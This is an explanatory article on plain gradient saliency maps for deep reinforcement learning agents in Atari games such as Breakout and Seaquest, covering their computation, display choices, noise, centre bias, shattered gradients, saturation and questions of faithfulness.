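# Plain input-gradient saliency maps in deep reinforcement learning: noise, centre bias and faithfulness

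## How a gradient map is computed for a game-playing agent

A saliency map is a picture that shows the supposed importance of each pixel in an image to a neural network's output. The simplest kind is the plain gradient map, also called the vanilla gradient or Jacobian saliency. It colours each pixel by how strongly a tiny change in that pixel would change one chosen output. Researchers first made these maps for image classifiers and soon afterwards for agents, which are programs that learn to act. The agents discussed here play video games from the screen image.

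Gradient maps have a poor reputation in deep reinforcement learning. In *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro (2020) found so much noise mixed in with the important features that they rated the method very poorly suited to debugging. Another concern is centre bias, a map's tendency to be brighter in the middle of the frame regardless of what the frame shows. Both problems matter for the map's faithfulness, which is how closely its scores match what the network actually uses. Seeing where noise or bias could enter requires knowing how the map is computed.

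### Breakout as a learning problem

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. In the Atari 2600 game Breakout, for example, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball at rows of bricks near the top. Each brick the ball hits disappears and earns points, and the player loses a life if the ball gets past the paddle. Helmboldt (2022) lists the four actions in *Evaluating Saliency Map Methods in Reinforcement Learning*: do nothing, fire (which launches a new ball), left and right. Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016) explain in *Graying the black box* that a good strategy is to dig a tunnel through one side of the bricks and send the ball up through it. The ball then bounces above the bricks and scores quickly, with little risk of getting past the paddle.

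The state, s, is the agent's present situation, in practice the last few screen images. The reward is the change in score after an action. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, often expressed as a probability for each one. The agent's goal is a high return, which is the sum of all future rewards, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor slightly below 1.

Three quantities describe how good things look under a given policy:

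- The action value, Q(s,a), is the expected return after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on.
- The state value, V(s), is the average of the action values, weighted by how likely the policy is to take each action.
- The advantage, A(s,a), is Q(s,a) minus V(s).

Suppose the ball is dropping just to the left of the paddle. Moving left is worth 5, any other action is worth 3, and the policy moves left 90% of the time. Then V is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 3 = 4.8, the advantage of moving left is 0.2, and the advantage of every other action is −1.8. When the ball is back up among the bricks, all four actions are worth about the same, so every advantage is close to zero, though V may be as high as before.

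Some agents use a network that outputs a value for each action, and they take the action with the highest value. Others use a network that outputs a state value and a raw score for each action, called a logit. A final step turns the logits into probabilities. A gradient map can be computed from any of these numbers.

### The network

Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues introduced the deep Q-network (DQN), the standard network for Atari games, in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013). It learns joystick actions from raw pixels, with no hand-made description of balls or paddles. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) still calls that step from pixels to policy a major achievement.

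The Atari 2600 draws colour frames of 210 by 160 pixels. Mnih and colleagues converted each frame to greyscale, shrank it to 110 by 84, and cropped it to an 84-by-84 square that roughly covers the playing area. They stacked the last four frames into one input, since a single frame does not show which way a ball is moving. The input is therefore 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 numbers, and a gradient map assigns a score to each.

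Three convolution layers come next. A convolution filter is a small grid of weights that slides across the image. At each position, the layer multiplies the values under the filter by the weights, sums the products, and adds a constant. A ReLU then leaves the result unchanged if it is positive and replaces it with zero otherwise. The stride is the number of pixels the filter moves at each step. With no padding around the border, a filter of width k and stride s has (n − k)/s + 1 positions across an image of width n. The first layer has filters of width 8 and stride 4, so across an image 84 pixels wide each filter has (84 − 8)/4 + 1 = 20 positions.

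| Layer | Filters | Stride | Size of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | none | none | 84 × 84, 4 frames |
| Convolution 1 | 32 of 8 × 8 | 4 | 20 × 20, 32 channels |
| Convolution 2 | 64 of 4 × 4 | 2 | 9 × 9, 64 channels |
| Convolution 3 | 64 of 3 × 3 | 1 | 7 × 7, 64 channels |
| Fully connected | none | none | 512 units |
| Output | none | none | one number per action (4 in Breakout) |

The 7-by-7 grid holds 3,136 numbers, and each of the 512 units in the fully connected layer has a separate weight for each number. Because a convolution filter applies the same weights everywhere on the screen, the fully connected layer is the first layer that can apply different weights to the bottom left corner and the top right.

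The 2013 network was smaller, with two convolution layers and 256 fully connected units. The table shows the filters that *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Schaul and colleagues, 2015) gives for the later DQN. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2025) still used three convolution layers and 512 units for four different learning algorithms, changing only the outputs. Much of what follows from this layout therefore applies to a large share of the published maps of Atari agents.

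### From one output back to the pixels

Pick one output f, say the action value of moving left, and one input x, the four frames at a particular moment. The plain gradient map gives pixel i the score

Mᵢ = |∂f/∂xᵢ|,

the absolute value of the derivative of f with respect to that pixel, taken at that input.

The reasoning behind the map comes from Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. They argue that in a linear model f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b, where each x is a pixel and each w is its weight, the size of a pixel's weight tells you how important the pixel is. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function approximates it close to any given image (the first-order Taylor expansion), and the weights of that function are the network's derivatives with respect to the pixels. The map therefore displays the weights of this local approximation. For a network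 made only of convolutions, fully connected layers and ReLUs, the approximation is exact until the image changes enough to switch a ReLU on or off.

Backpropagation, the procedure that also trains the network, computes all 28,224 derivatives together. During training it finds how an error changes with the weights. For a map the weights stay fixed and the procedure runs all the way down to the input. It goes like this:

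1. Run the network forward on the four frames and record, for every ReLU, whether its input was positive.
2. Put a 1 at the chosen output and a 0 at the others. The derivative of f with respect to each of the 512 units is then the weight that joins the unit to that output.
3. At each ReLU, let the derivative through unchanged if the unit was on and replace it with zero if the unit was off.
4. Go back through the fully connected layer. Each of the 3,136 numbers below it collects, from every unit that is on, that unit's derivative times the connecting weight.
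5. Go back through the three convolutions in the same way. Each grid cell, and finally each pixel, adds up contributions from every filter position that covered it, with the ReLU rule applying again between layers.

In matrix form, if C₁, C₂ and C₃ stand for the convolutions, F for the fully connected layer, w for the weights of the chosen output, and each D for a diagonal matrix of ones and zeros that records which ReLUs were on, the vector of derivatives is

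g = C₁ᵀ D₁ C₂ᵀ D₂ C₃ᵀ D₃ Fᵀ D₄ w.

The weights in this product are the same for every frame, and only the ones and zeros change. Any difference between the maps of two frames therefore comes from which ReLUs were on.

Computing the map takes only one forward pass and one backward pass. Changing the input values one at a time and re-running the network would give the same numbers if the changes were small enough, but it would take 28,224 extra forward passes.

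The last step is to turn the derivatives into a picture. For a DQN playing Breakout, Helmboldt uses the action with the highest action value as the chosen output. Helmboldt then takes absolute values, adds up the four frames' scores at each screen position, rescales the result and applies a colour scale. Others make different choices at this stage, which visibly change the picture.

### Two pixels by hand

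A toy network with two pixels and one ReLU is enough to show the arithmetic. Let

z = 2x₁ − x₂ − 0.3, h = ReLU(z), f = 3h + 1.

For the image x₁ = 0.6, x₂ = 0.4, the forward pass gives z = 1.2 − 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5, h = 0.5 and f = 2.5. In the backward pass, the derivative of f with respect to h is 3. Because z is positive, the ReLU leaves this derivative unchanged, so the derivative with respect to z is also 3. Multiplying by the two pixel weights gives 3 × 2 = 6 for the first pixel and 3 × (−1) = −3 for the second. The map shows the absolute values, 6 and 3. We can check the first value by raising x₁ by 0.01, which raises z to 0.52 and f to 2.56. The increase in f is 0.06, six times the change in x₁.

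If the first pixel darkens to 0.2, then z = 0.4 − 0.4 − 0.3 = −0.3, so the ReLU outputs 0 and f = 1. Both derivatives are zero, so the map is blank.

### Sensitivity is not the same as use

A gradient map shows which tiny changes to the input would change the output fastest. Simonyan and colleagues describe the bright pixels this way, as those that "need to be changed the least to affect the class score the most". Readers usually want to know what the agent used when it chose an action, such as moving left, which is a different question. The two are easy to confuse. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), for example, introduces the map through the same derivative and then describes the pixels with large values as the ones "the network pays attention to".

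In the toy network's second image, the map is blank, yet the output is 1 precisely because the first pixel is dark. Brightening that pixel to 0.6 would raise the output to 2.5. A pixel that adds nothing to the sum can also score highly. If x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0, the second pixel is black, but its score is still 3 because a little light there would lower the output. Most of a Breakout screen is black, and a patch of empty background might score highly for a similar reason, if a faint dot there would register as a ball. Whether the agent "uses" that patch depends on what one means by the word, but it would be wrong to take the bright spot on the map for an object the agent has noticed.

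A related objection is that the nudges are unrealistic. In 2018, Greydanus and colleagues proposed perturbation maps for Atari agents, made by blurring a patch of the screen and measuring the change in output. Rosynski and colleagues report that the Greydanus group criticised gradient methods because they can pick out changes with no physical meaning. That seems right for single pixels, since the game never draws a frame in which one pixel of the ball is very slightly greyer. Rosynski and colleagues reply that this is not always a problem in practice, but their best results came from guided backpropagation, a modified gradient, so those results do little to support the plain map.

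Inspecting a saliency map cannot show whether it is faithful to the network. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (Maier, Bayer and Krauss, 2026) points out that nobody has independent knowledge of why a deep network produced a given output, so a map can be plausible, confident and wrong. The paper rebuilds the Atari console as a differentiable program whose workings are fully known, so that researchers can check a gradient explanation of the console against its real mechanism. They have no such reference for the network playing the game, so they have to test the faithfulness of its maps indirectly.

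### From image classifiers to agents

The usual starting point for deep networks is a 2013 paper by Simonyan and colleagues, who credit Baehrens and colleagues with a similar technique in 2010. They used the gradient maps of a classifier trained only on labels such as "dog" to guess where the object was in an image. In the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest, this gave an error rate of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, which is respectable for a method that never trained on locations. The result is good evidence that the bright pixels tend to lie on or near the object, but weaker evidence about which pixels the classifier relied on. Even this check is harder to run for an agent, because no label marks the part of a Breakout frame that ought to matter.

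*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019), a critical study of saliency maps in reinforcement learning, credits Wang and colleagues with bringing the method to agents. Their "dueling" network splits after the convolution layers into one branch for the state value and another for the advantages, then combines them into action values. To find out what each branch had learned, they computed one map from the state value and one from the advantage of the best action. They overlaid the maps in red on frames of the driving game Enduro and reported that the two branches responded to different parts of the road.

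Zahavy and colleagues used the maps alongside other tools. They recorded 120,000 game states from a trained DQN, plotted them so that states with similar activity in the 512-unit layer lay close together, and built a viewer that showed the frame and gradient map for any point the user clicked. They also examined Breakout's second screen, which repeats the first except for the score on display. The best agents of the time stalled at around 450 of a possible 896 points, roughly where the first screen ends. The gradient maps highlighted the score digits, and Zahavy and colleagues took this as support for the idea that the network based its value estimates on the score and so failed to transfer its skill to the new screen.

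The map shows that small changes to the digits would shift the value estimate, but it cannot show that this sensitivity is why the agents stalled. Zahavy and colleagues suggested training an agent that never receives those pixels, which would help test that explanation.

Gradient maps have since become a minority choice for explaining agents. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, counts 32 works on saliency maps, of which 15 build an attention mechanism into the agent, 10 perturb the image and only 7 use gradients. At least four of those seven use Grad-CAM, which takes the gradient at a convolution layer rather than at the pixels. Researchers now often use the plain map for comparison. Beylier and colleagues, for instance, chose a different method for their main analysis because it gives sharper maps, then checked whether their key results held with plain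 gradients.

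## What the maps look like, and how display choices shape them

Researchers have mostly judged agents' gradient maps by looking at them. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) gave the best-known verdict in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, where they printed a gradient map beside one of their own perturbation maps. Both maps showed an actor-critic agent, whose network outputs action probabilities (the actor) and an estimate of the state value (the critic). The researchers said they developed another method because of the "generally poor quality" of gradient maps. In the 2017 workshop version, they wrote more specifically that the gradient maps were difficult to interpret when viewed over entire games.

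Greydanus and colleagues compared the gradient and perturbation maps only by eye, and some of the difference comes from how they made the perturbation map. The agent's input was 80 by 80 pixels, so a gradient map has 6,400 scores per frame. They computed a perturbation score only at every fifth pixel in each direction, which gives 16 × 16 = 256 scores, and they got each score by blurring a soft-edged patch several pixels wide. They then enlarged the result to the size of the game screen. A map made this way cannot show single-pixel speckle, whatever the network computes, so its smoothness is not evidence that it is more faithful.

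### Six pairings of agent and game

Rosynski and colleagues looked at a wider range of agents, using the games Breakout and Seaquest. Two of their four agents learn action values. One is a dueling Q-network, and the other is a version of it with an attention mechanism and a memory layer that carries information from one frame to the next. The other two are actor-critic agents trained with A3C, one with a memory layer and one without. In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine, shoots fish, picks up divers and has to surface before the oxygen runs out.

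| Agent | Game | What they reported in the plain gradient maps |
|---|---|---|
| Dueling Q-network | Breakout | The gap in the bricks where the ball can break through |
| Dueling Q-network | Seaquest | Some signal on the submarine and the oxygen bar, but "very noisy" |
| Q-network with attention and memory | Seaquest | The collected divers and the empty oxygen bar, but "very noisy" |
| A3C | Breakout | Actor: nothing visible until multiplied by 250. Critic: "arbitrary gradients around the ball" |
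| A3C | Seaquest | Actor: too faint to see. Critic: fish at the submarine's usual depth |
| A3C with memory | Seaquest | Pictures without comment |

The Q-network with attention and memory was by far the best-trained of the agents, with 9,521 points on Seaquest, but its maps were still very noisy, so poor training alone does not explain the noise. The real features began to appear early in training. A copy of the same network saved after 325 episodes, when most of its actions had been random, already had some gradients around the objects.

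It is often hard to tell which bright spots are noise. In the A3C critic's Seaquest maps, Rosynski and colleagues saw strong gradients on the fish near the submarine's depth and almost none elsewhere, except for occasional bright spots beside the submarine where there was no fish. Those spots may be meaningless, or they may correctly mark places where faint traces of a fish would change the value estimate.

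Readers can just as easily mistake noise for evidence that an object matters to the agent. If 5% of a map's pixels light up at random, the chance that at least one bright pixel lands on an object covering 40 pixels is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%. Anyone who knows the rules of Seaquest expects the oxygen bar to matter and will tend to find something there. In one frame, the gradient map marked the empty oxygen bar, and Rosynski and colleagues gave this as the reason the agent had surfaced.

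Zahavy and colleagues read their own Seaquest maps in a similar way. In one frame the map marked a diver, and they wrote that the network had mistaken the diver for an enemy. The evidence for that reading is that the agent was shooting at the diver, since the map would also mark a diver the network had recognised correctly. Beylier and colleagues warn that interpreting a few frames from a trained agent in this way is prone to after-the-fact storytelling and confirmation bias.

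### How much brightness falls on the background

Measurements of saliency maps are rarer than pictures of them. In *Policy Distillation with Selective Input Gradient Regularization for Efficient Interpretability*, Xing, Nagata and colleagues (2022) measured maps from a small grid world in which a red agent has to fetch a green object and ignore a blue and a yellow one. They counted the agent and the target as important and the empty tiles as unimportant, and left out the walls and the two distractors. They scaled each map so that its brightest pixel was 1, then added up the scores in each region. Over 10,000 states, the totals for plain gradient maps averaged 56 on the important tiles and 278 on the empty ones. For perturbation maps of the same policy, the totals averaged 86 and 78.

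So 83% of the brightness that Xing and colleagues counted in the gradient maps fell on empty floor, but there is far more floor than anything else. If the walls take up the outer ring of the 8-by-8 grid, 32 tiles are empty and 2 are important, which makes an important tile about three times as bright as an empty one (28 against 8.7). Xing and colleagues also computed the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen important pixel outscores a randomly chosen unimportant one. It was 0.84 for plain gradients and 0.99 for the perturbation maps; guesswork would give 0.5. The gradient maps were noisy, but they carried a good deal of information about where the objects were. These scores don't measure whether the maps were faithful, because Xing and colleagues decided what was important from the rules of the task.

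Beylier and colleagues made a similar measurement in three variants of Pong that they built, with 50 agents for each. More than 60% of the brightness of the gradient maps was on the background. That share is still smaller than a perfectly even map would give, because the background fills most of a Pong frame. They took gradients from the last hidden layer, so the figure may not hold exactly for gradients of the agent's outputs. Perturbation maps also put more than 60% of their brightness on the background, so they are not always sharper than gradient maps.

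Diffuse brightness in a saliency map can end up on the wrong object. Beylier and colleagues found that gradient and perturbation maps gave more weight to the agent's score display than their main method did. They suspect that some of the paddle's brightness spilled onto the score when the paddle was near the top of the screen.

Some published maps look much cleaner than scattered speckle. *Carl-Lead* (2021) presents a driving agent that senses its surroundings by lidar, a laser range-finder. At a T-junction, the gradient map of the agent's highest action value was brightest around the nearby vehicles. This example covers only a few moments from one drive.

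### Brightness in the middle of the frame

There is much less evidence that the maps are brightest in the centre. Xing and colleagues trained another agent to drive on a highway in CARLA, a driving simulator, from a 128-by-128 camera image. They describe its plain gradient maps as noisy and bright only in the central region in each of a series of successive frames. In four other example states, the maps were hard to tell apart.

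A bias towards the centre is plausible because the gradient maps did not follow nearby vehicles as they moved around the frame, even though perturbation maps showed that the same policy's output depended on them. The evidence is limited to one agent and a handful of pictures, however, and an agent could also produce much the same map every time if it relied on things that stay in one place. The road ahead is usually near the middle of a forward-facing camera's image, and Xing and colleagues note that the agent's own car always appears in the same region.

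No published study appears to have measured centre bias in agents' gradient maps directly, but research on human vision suggests a way to do it. People tend to look at the middle of a scene, and *Computational Attention System for Children, Adults and Elderly* (2019) measures this by averaging all the maps for an age group and taking the distance from the average map's centre of mass to the central pixel.

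That measure would not be enough for agents, because an even map also has its centre of mass in the middle. A better one might be the share of brightness inside the central 42-by-42 square of an 84-by-84 map, which is 25% when the map is even. This share would have to be averaged over many frames, including frames from games whose objects stay near the edges. In Breakout the ball often crosses the middle of the screen, so some central brightness would be legitimate.

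### From derivatives to a picture

A saliency map starts as a list of positive and negative numbers, and researchers must choose how to turn them into colours. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), working with image classifiers in *SmoothGrad*, call this step "surprisingly nuanced" and found that it can greatly affect the impression a map gives.

Maps differ in how they treat the sign of the derivative, which is positive where brightening a pixel raises the output and negative where it lowers the output. Rosynski and colleagues coloured positive values green and negative values red, while Wang and colleagues took absolute values. *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo* (2024) describes a composite method, guided Grad-CAM, that discards negative values and keeps only features with a positive influence on the action.

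Discarding negative values can remove the object that matters. Smilkov and colleagues point out that a dark ball on a bright background would have a negative gradient even when the classifier is detecting the ball. They got clearer maps for photographs by taking absolute values, but they consider the positive sign meaningful for handwritten digits, which are always white in their data. Breakout's ball is always light on black, so it is probably closer to the digits, and taking absolute values may discard useful information.

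The sign also matters when several frames are combined into one picture. Suppose the derivative at one screen position is +3 in the newest frame and −3 in the frame before, as it might be in a network that responds to movement. Adding them gives 0, so the pixel is dark, but adding their absolute values gives 6. Rosynski and colleagues avoided the problem by showing only the newest frame, but with a four-frame input this leaves out three-quarters of the derivatives.

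Dividing each map by its own largest value, the obvious way to scale brightness, can change a pixel's brightness even when its derivative stays the same. Suppose a pixel's derivative is 1 in two successive frames, while the largest derivative is 2 in the first frame and 8 in the second. The pixel drops from 50% brightness to 12.5%. Dividing by the largest value in the whole episode would keep its brightness constant. Rosynski and colleagues tried both methods on their videos and found that per-frame scaling made the gradients flash more strongly. They report this for guided backpropagation, but the same arithmetic applies to plain gradients.

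Per-frame scaling also hides how large the derivatives are, because it makes the brightest pixel of even the faintest map fully bright. Wang and colleagues reported that in Enduro the advantage branch responded little to an open road and much more when a car was immediately ahead. Overall brightness can show such a difference only if both frames share a scale. Per-frame scaling would also have made the A3C actor's maps visible without multiplying the gradients by 250, but readers would not have known how small those gradients were.

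A single extreme pixel can spoil either kind of scaling. Smilkov and colleagues observed that a few pixels often have much higher gradients than average, and that without a correction the map may come out "almost entirely black". They therefore clip the values at the 99th percentile, which only 1% of pixels exceed.

Suppose an 84-by-84 map has one outlier pixel with the value 10, an object whose 100 pixels each have the value 1, and a background whose pixels each have the value 0.1. Dividing by the maximum shows the outlier at full brightness and the object at a tenth of that. Clipping the map at its 99th percentile before dividing shows both at full brightness. One per cent of the map's 7,056 pixels is about 70, so the 99th percentile falls among the object's pixels and the outlier is capped at 1.

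| Pixels | Value | Brightness without clipping | With clipping, object of 100 pixels | With clipping, object of 20 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier | 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Object | 1 | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| Background | 0.1 | 1% | 10% | 100% |

Clipping also brightens the background, from 1% to 10%, so the object is still ten times as bright as its surroundings. The result is worse in the last column, where the object has only 20 pixels. The 99th percentile then falls in the background, so the cap is 0.1 and the whole map turns white. Real backgrounds vary, so the effect would usually be milder. But the ball in Breakout covers only a few pixels, so a cap that works well for photographs may remove the difference in brightness between the ball and the noise.

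Yang, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *Learn to Interpret Atari Agents*, used a more drastic cut-off and set every non-zero value to 1. Their agent has an attention module that scores each cell of a 7-by-7 grid, and they took the gradient of the highest score with respect to the pixels. They found that the binary map located essentially the same objects as the graded one, and preferred it because it was easier to view. The cut-off works here because each grid cell depends on only a limited patch of the screen, so the derivatives everywhere else are exactly zero. An ordinary action value depends on the whole grid, so the same cut-off would mark nearly the entire frame.

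Researchers then usually lay the map over a game frame. If the frame is larger than the network's input, they must first enlarge the map, and a method that blends neighbouring values will soften the speckle. Rosynski and colleagues laid the frame over the gradients at 50% opacity, which makes it easier to match bright spots to objects. Wang and colleagues put the greyscale frame in the green and blue channels of a colour image and the map in the red channel. A high score then appears vivid red on a black background but white on a white object, where all three channels are full. Speckle on empty background is therefore easier to see than an equally high score on a white ball.

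Yang and colleagues multiplied their mask by the frame. Smilkov and colleagues warn that after multiplication by the input, a pixel with the value 0 can never show up, however large its gradient. On a Breakout screen, this would remove the speckle from the black background and leave the bricks, paddle and ball, so the map would look clean whatever the gradients in the background were.

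## Why the slope at one image is an erratic measure of importance

Colour scales and clipping can make speckle look better or worse, but the derivatives themselves are scattered. Several explanations start from the fact that a gradient map gives the slope of the network's output at only one image. The slope may be quite different at a nearby image.

### A patchwork of linear pieces

A ReLU network is exactly linear until a ReLU switches on or off, so its gradient is the same for all neighbouring images that share one on-off pattern. These images form a linear region. The gradient jumps at the boundary between two regions.

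The two-pixel network described earlier has one ReLU and therefore two regions. With the second pixel at 0.4, the ReLU switches on when the first pixel rises above 0.35. The map shows 6 and 3 when the first pixel is 0.351 and is blank when it is 0.349, although the output only falls from 1.006 to 1. Two images can therefore be indistinguishable to a viewer and produce almost the same output, yet have completely different maps.

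The DQN has 21,632 ReLUs, with 12,800 in the first convolution layer, 5,184 in the second, 3,136 in the third and 512 in the fully connected layer. In *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Cohan, Rolnick and colleagues (2022) counted region boundaries in smaller agents, with networks of 32 to 192 units trained to control simulated walking and swimming bodies. They counted the points where a ReLU switched along straight lines between successive states. The number of boundaries depended mainly on the number of units, and only slightly on the number of layers. Along the finished agent's path, the count rose by about 50% over training.

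So the patchwork in these agents was much the same before and after learning, and did not become dramatically finer in the situations they visited most. But these agents received short lists of numbers describing the body, so the result may not hold for agents that learn from pixels.

### Shattered gradients

The gradient can jump many times without being erratic if each jump is small. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) studied how these jumps add up. They built a network that took a single number as input and had 200 ReLUs in each hidden layer, gave it random weights, and computed the derivative at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2.

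With one hidden layer, the derivative resembled a random walk. When a ReLU switches on or off, it adds or removes only one small term in a sum of many, so neighbouring inputs have similar derivatives. With 24 layers, the derivative looked like white noise, and its value at one input was almost unrelated to its value at the next. Balduzzi and colleagues call such gradients shattered.

Balduzzi and colleagues explain this by counting paths through the network. The derivative adds up the products of the weights along every path from input to output whose units are all on. In an untrained network these products are random and average zero, so the derivatives at two inputs are correlated only through the paths they share. They assume that half of the units in each layer are on for any one input and a quarter are on for both inputs. A unit that is on for the first input then has a one-in-two chance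 of being on for the second, so the correlation after L layers is 1/2ᴸ.

Skip connections slow the decay. They add a layer's input directly to its output, so some paths bypass the ReLUs. In the simplest version the correlation is (3/4)ᴸ, which gives these values:

| ReLU layers | Correlation without skip connections | Correlation with skip connections |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6% | 32% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 6% |
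| 24 | 0.000006% | 0.1% |

The decay is even slower with batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's values to a standard mean and spread. If the network also multiplies each layer's contribution by 0.1, the correlation is still about 0.7 after 100 layers. Balduzzi and colleagues found the same pattern in untrained convolutional networks given small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset. At 50 layers, the gradients for different photographs kept their visible structure only in the network with skip connections.

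In *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution*, Goh, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2020) drew on this work to explain speckle in maps of image classifiers. They suggest that the scattered pixels may accurately show the gradient of a deep network. However, the classifiers they examined had 121 and 152 layers, while the DQN has only four layers of ReLUs.

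For four layers, the formula gives a correlation of 1/16 between two unrelated frames. Successive frames of a game are much more alike. If 95% of the units that are on in one frame stay on in the next, the same argument gives a correlation of 0.95⁴, or about 0.81, compared with 0.29 for a 24-layer network. The 95% is made up, but the calculation shows that the correlation falls much less in a shallow network. Balduzzi and colleagues analyse only untrained networks and expect training to reduce shattering. They also found that without batch normalisation, which the DQN lacks, two inputs share more active units in deeper layers than the formula assumes.

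Shattering concerns how one derivative changes from image to image, while speckle is variation from pixel to pixel within one image's map. The derivatives of a linear network with random weights don't change from image to image, yet its map is pure speckle. Shattering might help explain why agents' maps flicker during a game, but it is a weak explanation for the speckle in a single frame's map, at least in networks this shallow.

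### Saturation

The slope can also be misleading where it doesn't jump. Take a network with one input and the output

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x).

If the output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1, the slope at x = 2 is zero. The map is therefore blank there, although the input has raised the output by 1 compared with x = 0. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a mathematical classification of attribution methods, lists this problem, called saturation, as a basic failing of the plain gradient, because a feature can change the prediction substantially and still score near zero where the function is locally flat.

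This could happen when an agent receives the same information twice. Suppose x₁ and x₂ stand for signs of the ball in two successive frames, and the output is 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂). When both signs have strength 1, the output is 1 and both slopes are zero. Erasing either sign leaves the output at 1, but erasing both lowers it to 0. The gradient map therefore misses the ball, as would a perturbation map made by covering the ball in only one frame at a time.

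Saturation makes important things dark. When each frame is scaled to its own maximum, it can also make unimportant things bright. For example, if saturation cuts the ball's derivative from 1 to 0.05 while the background's stays at 0.1, the background goes from 10% brightness to 100%.

### Pixels that never change

Game screens differ from photographs in that parts of them hardly ever change. In a linear model f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b, trained to reduce the squared error ½(f − y)², where y is the correct answer, the update to pixel i's weight is proportional to

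(f − y)xᵢ.

If a pixel is 0 in every training image, the update to its weight is always zero. The weight keeps its random initial value, and the gradient map shows that value as if it were an importance score. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step, would gradually bring it close to zero.

When two pixels always match, such as neighbouring pixels inside a wall, their weights receive identical updates, so training never changes the difference between the weights. If they start at 0.03 and −0.02 and training raises each by 0.5, they end at 0.53 and 0.48. The map then shows a slight difference between the pixels that comes from the starting weights rather than the task.

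*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) proves a general version of this for networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs. If every training image has a zero component in some direction, and training uses no weight decay or other regularisation, the first layer's weights in that direction keep exactly their starting values.

The DQN's first layer avoids this problem because it applies the same filters to an always-black corner as to the places where the ball and bricks are. The fully connected layer is more exposed because it has separate weights for each grid cell. Suppose a cell covers a part of the screen that never changes. If its ReLU is always off, it blocks the gradient, so its leftover initial weights don't affect the map. If the ReLU is always on, the cell outputs the same positive number in every frame. Its weights are updated,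 but the updates can't reflect changes at that spot because there are none. The gradient in that part of the map then combines trained filters with fully connected weights that are partly left over from initialization.

This illustration comes from arithmetic, not from measuring an agent. Evidence from image classifiers suggests that the effect is small. In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) compared the gradients of classifiers before and after training on four datasets. The gradients after training were at least ten times as large and uncorrelated with the earlier ones, so Shah and colleagues concluded that leftover randomness plays little part. However, they pooled all pixels of all images, and a test on a game would need to examine the unchanging areas separately.

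Their result need not conflict with that of Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), who report in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps* that classifiers' gradients fluctuate considerably with the random start of training. A different start can lead training to a different solution, with a different map, even if no trace of the original weights survives. For someone reading the maps, this is arguably worse than leftover initial weights, because it could affect the moving parts of the screen as well as the static ones.

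### Kim and colleagues' comparison of causes

In *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019) complained that researchers had built a series of new methods on explanations nobody had properly checked. They identified three in earlier work:

- **Truthful noise.** The scattered pixels really are crucial to the network's decision, however odd they look.
- **Discontinuity.** The gradient jumps between linear regions, and the noise consists of meaningless local variation.
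- **Saturation.** Important features have small gradients because the output has flattened out.

They credit the first idea to Smilkov and colleagues, who also proposed the second and designed SmoothGrad to average out the jumps. Kim and colleagues added their own explanation, that the network fails to filter out irrelevant features. If a patch of background produces a positive value at a ReLU, that value passes to the next layer, and the gradient can then flow back to the patch.

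Their main experiment tested the truthful-noise hypothesis. They replaced the upper left corner of every CIFAR-10 training image with the same 10-by-10 patch of random pixels and trained a convolutional network on the altered images. The patch carried no information about the photograph's content, and accuracy hardly changed. The gradient maps were still clearly not blank inside the patch.

A second experiment used 100 correctly classified images in which Kim and colleagues had marked the outline of the object. They switched off units in the middle layers, in random order, at positions either on the object or on the background. Switching off the object's units reduced the correct class's lead over other classes much more than switching off the background's units. Yet in pictures of the layers' activity, the network seemed to pass on background features about as readily as object features.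 Their explanation depends on this last observation, which they made by eye, and they left a proper count to future work.

Kim and colleagues also traced gradients backwards through Inception V4, a much larger classifier. In the layers near the output, irrelevant regions had relatively small gradients. The noise grew as the gradient passed through more layers towards the pixels, and they attributed this growth to repeated multiplication.

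The patch experiment is good evidence that bright pixels need not be informative. It is less clear that the maps are "untruthful", as Kim and colleagues put it, because the network is sensitive to the patch even though the patch is useless for telling a cat from a truck. The map can be trusted to show where a stray pixel could throw the agent off, but not what the agent relies on to play well.

Kim and colleagues found that removing the top-ranked pixels from a classifier's images and retraining it hurt accuracy no more than removing random pixels. This is also evidence against the stronger claim that the noise in a saliency map truthfully shows which pixels matter.

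None of these experiments tests discontinuity or saturation directly, so they don't rule either out. The explanations are also compatible, because an irrelevant feature can pass through the layers of a network whose gradient also jumps.

### Places where something could have been

Shah and colleagues found another cause by building a dataset in which they knew which part of each image mattered. Each image had two blocks, one above the other. One block contained a handwritten 0 or 1, which the networks had to identify, and the other contained a fixed pattern of lines. The digit was equally likely to be at the top or the bottom. The trained networks were right 99.99% of the time, and blanking out the pattern changed almost none of their answers. But the gradient maps highlighted both blocks.

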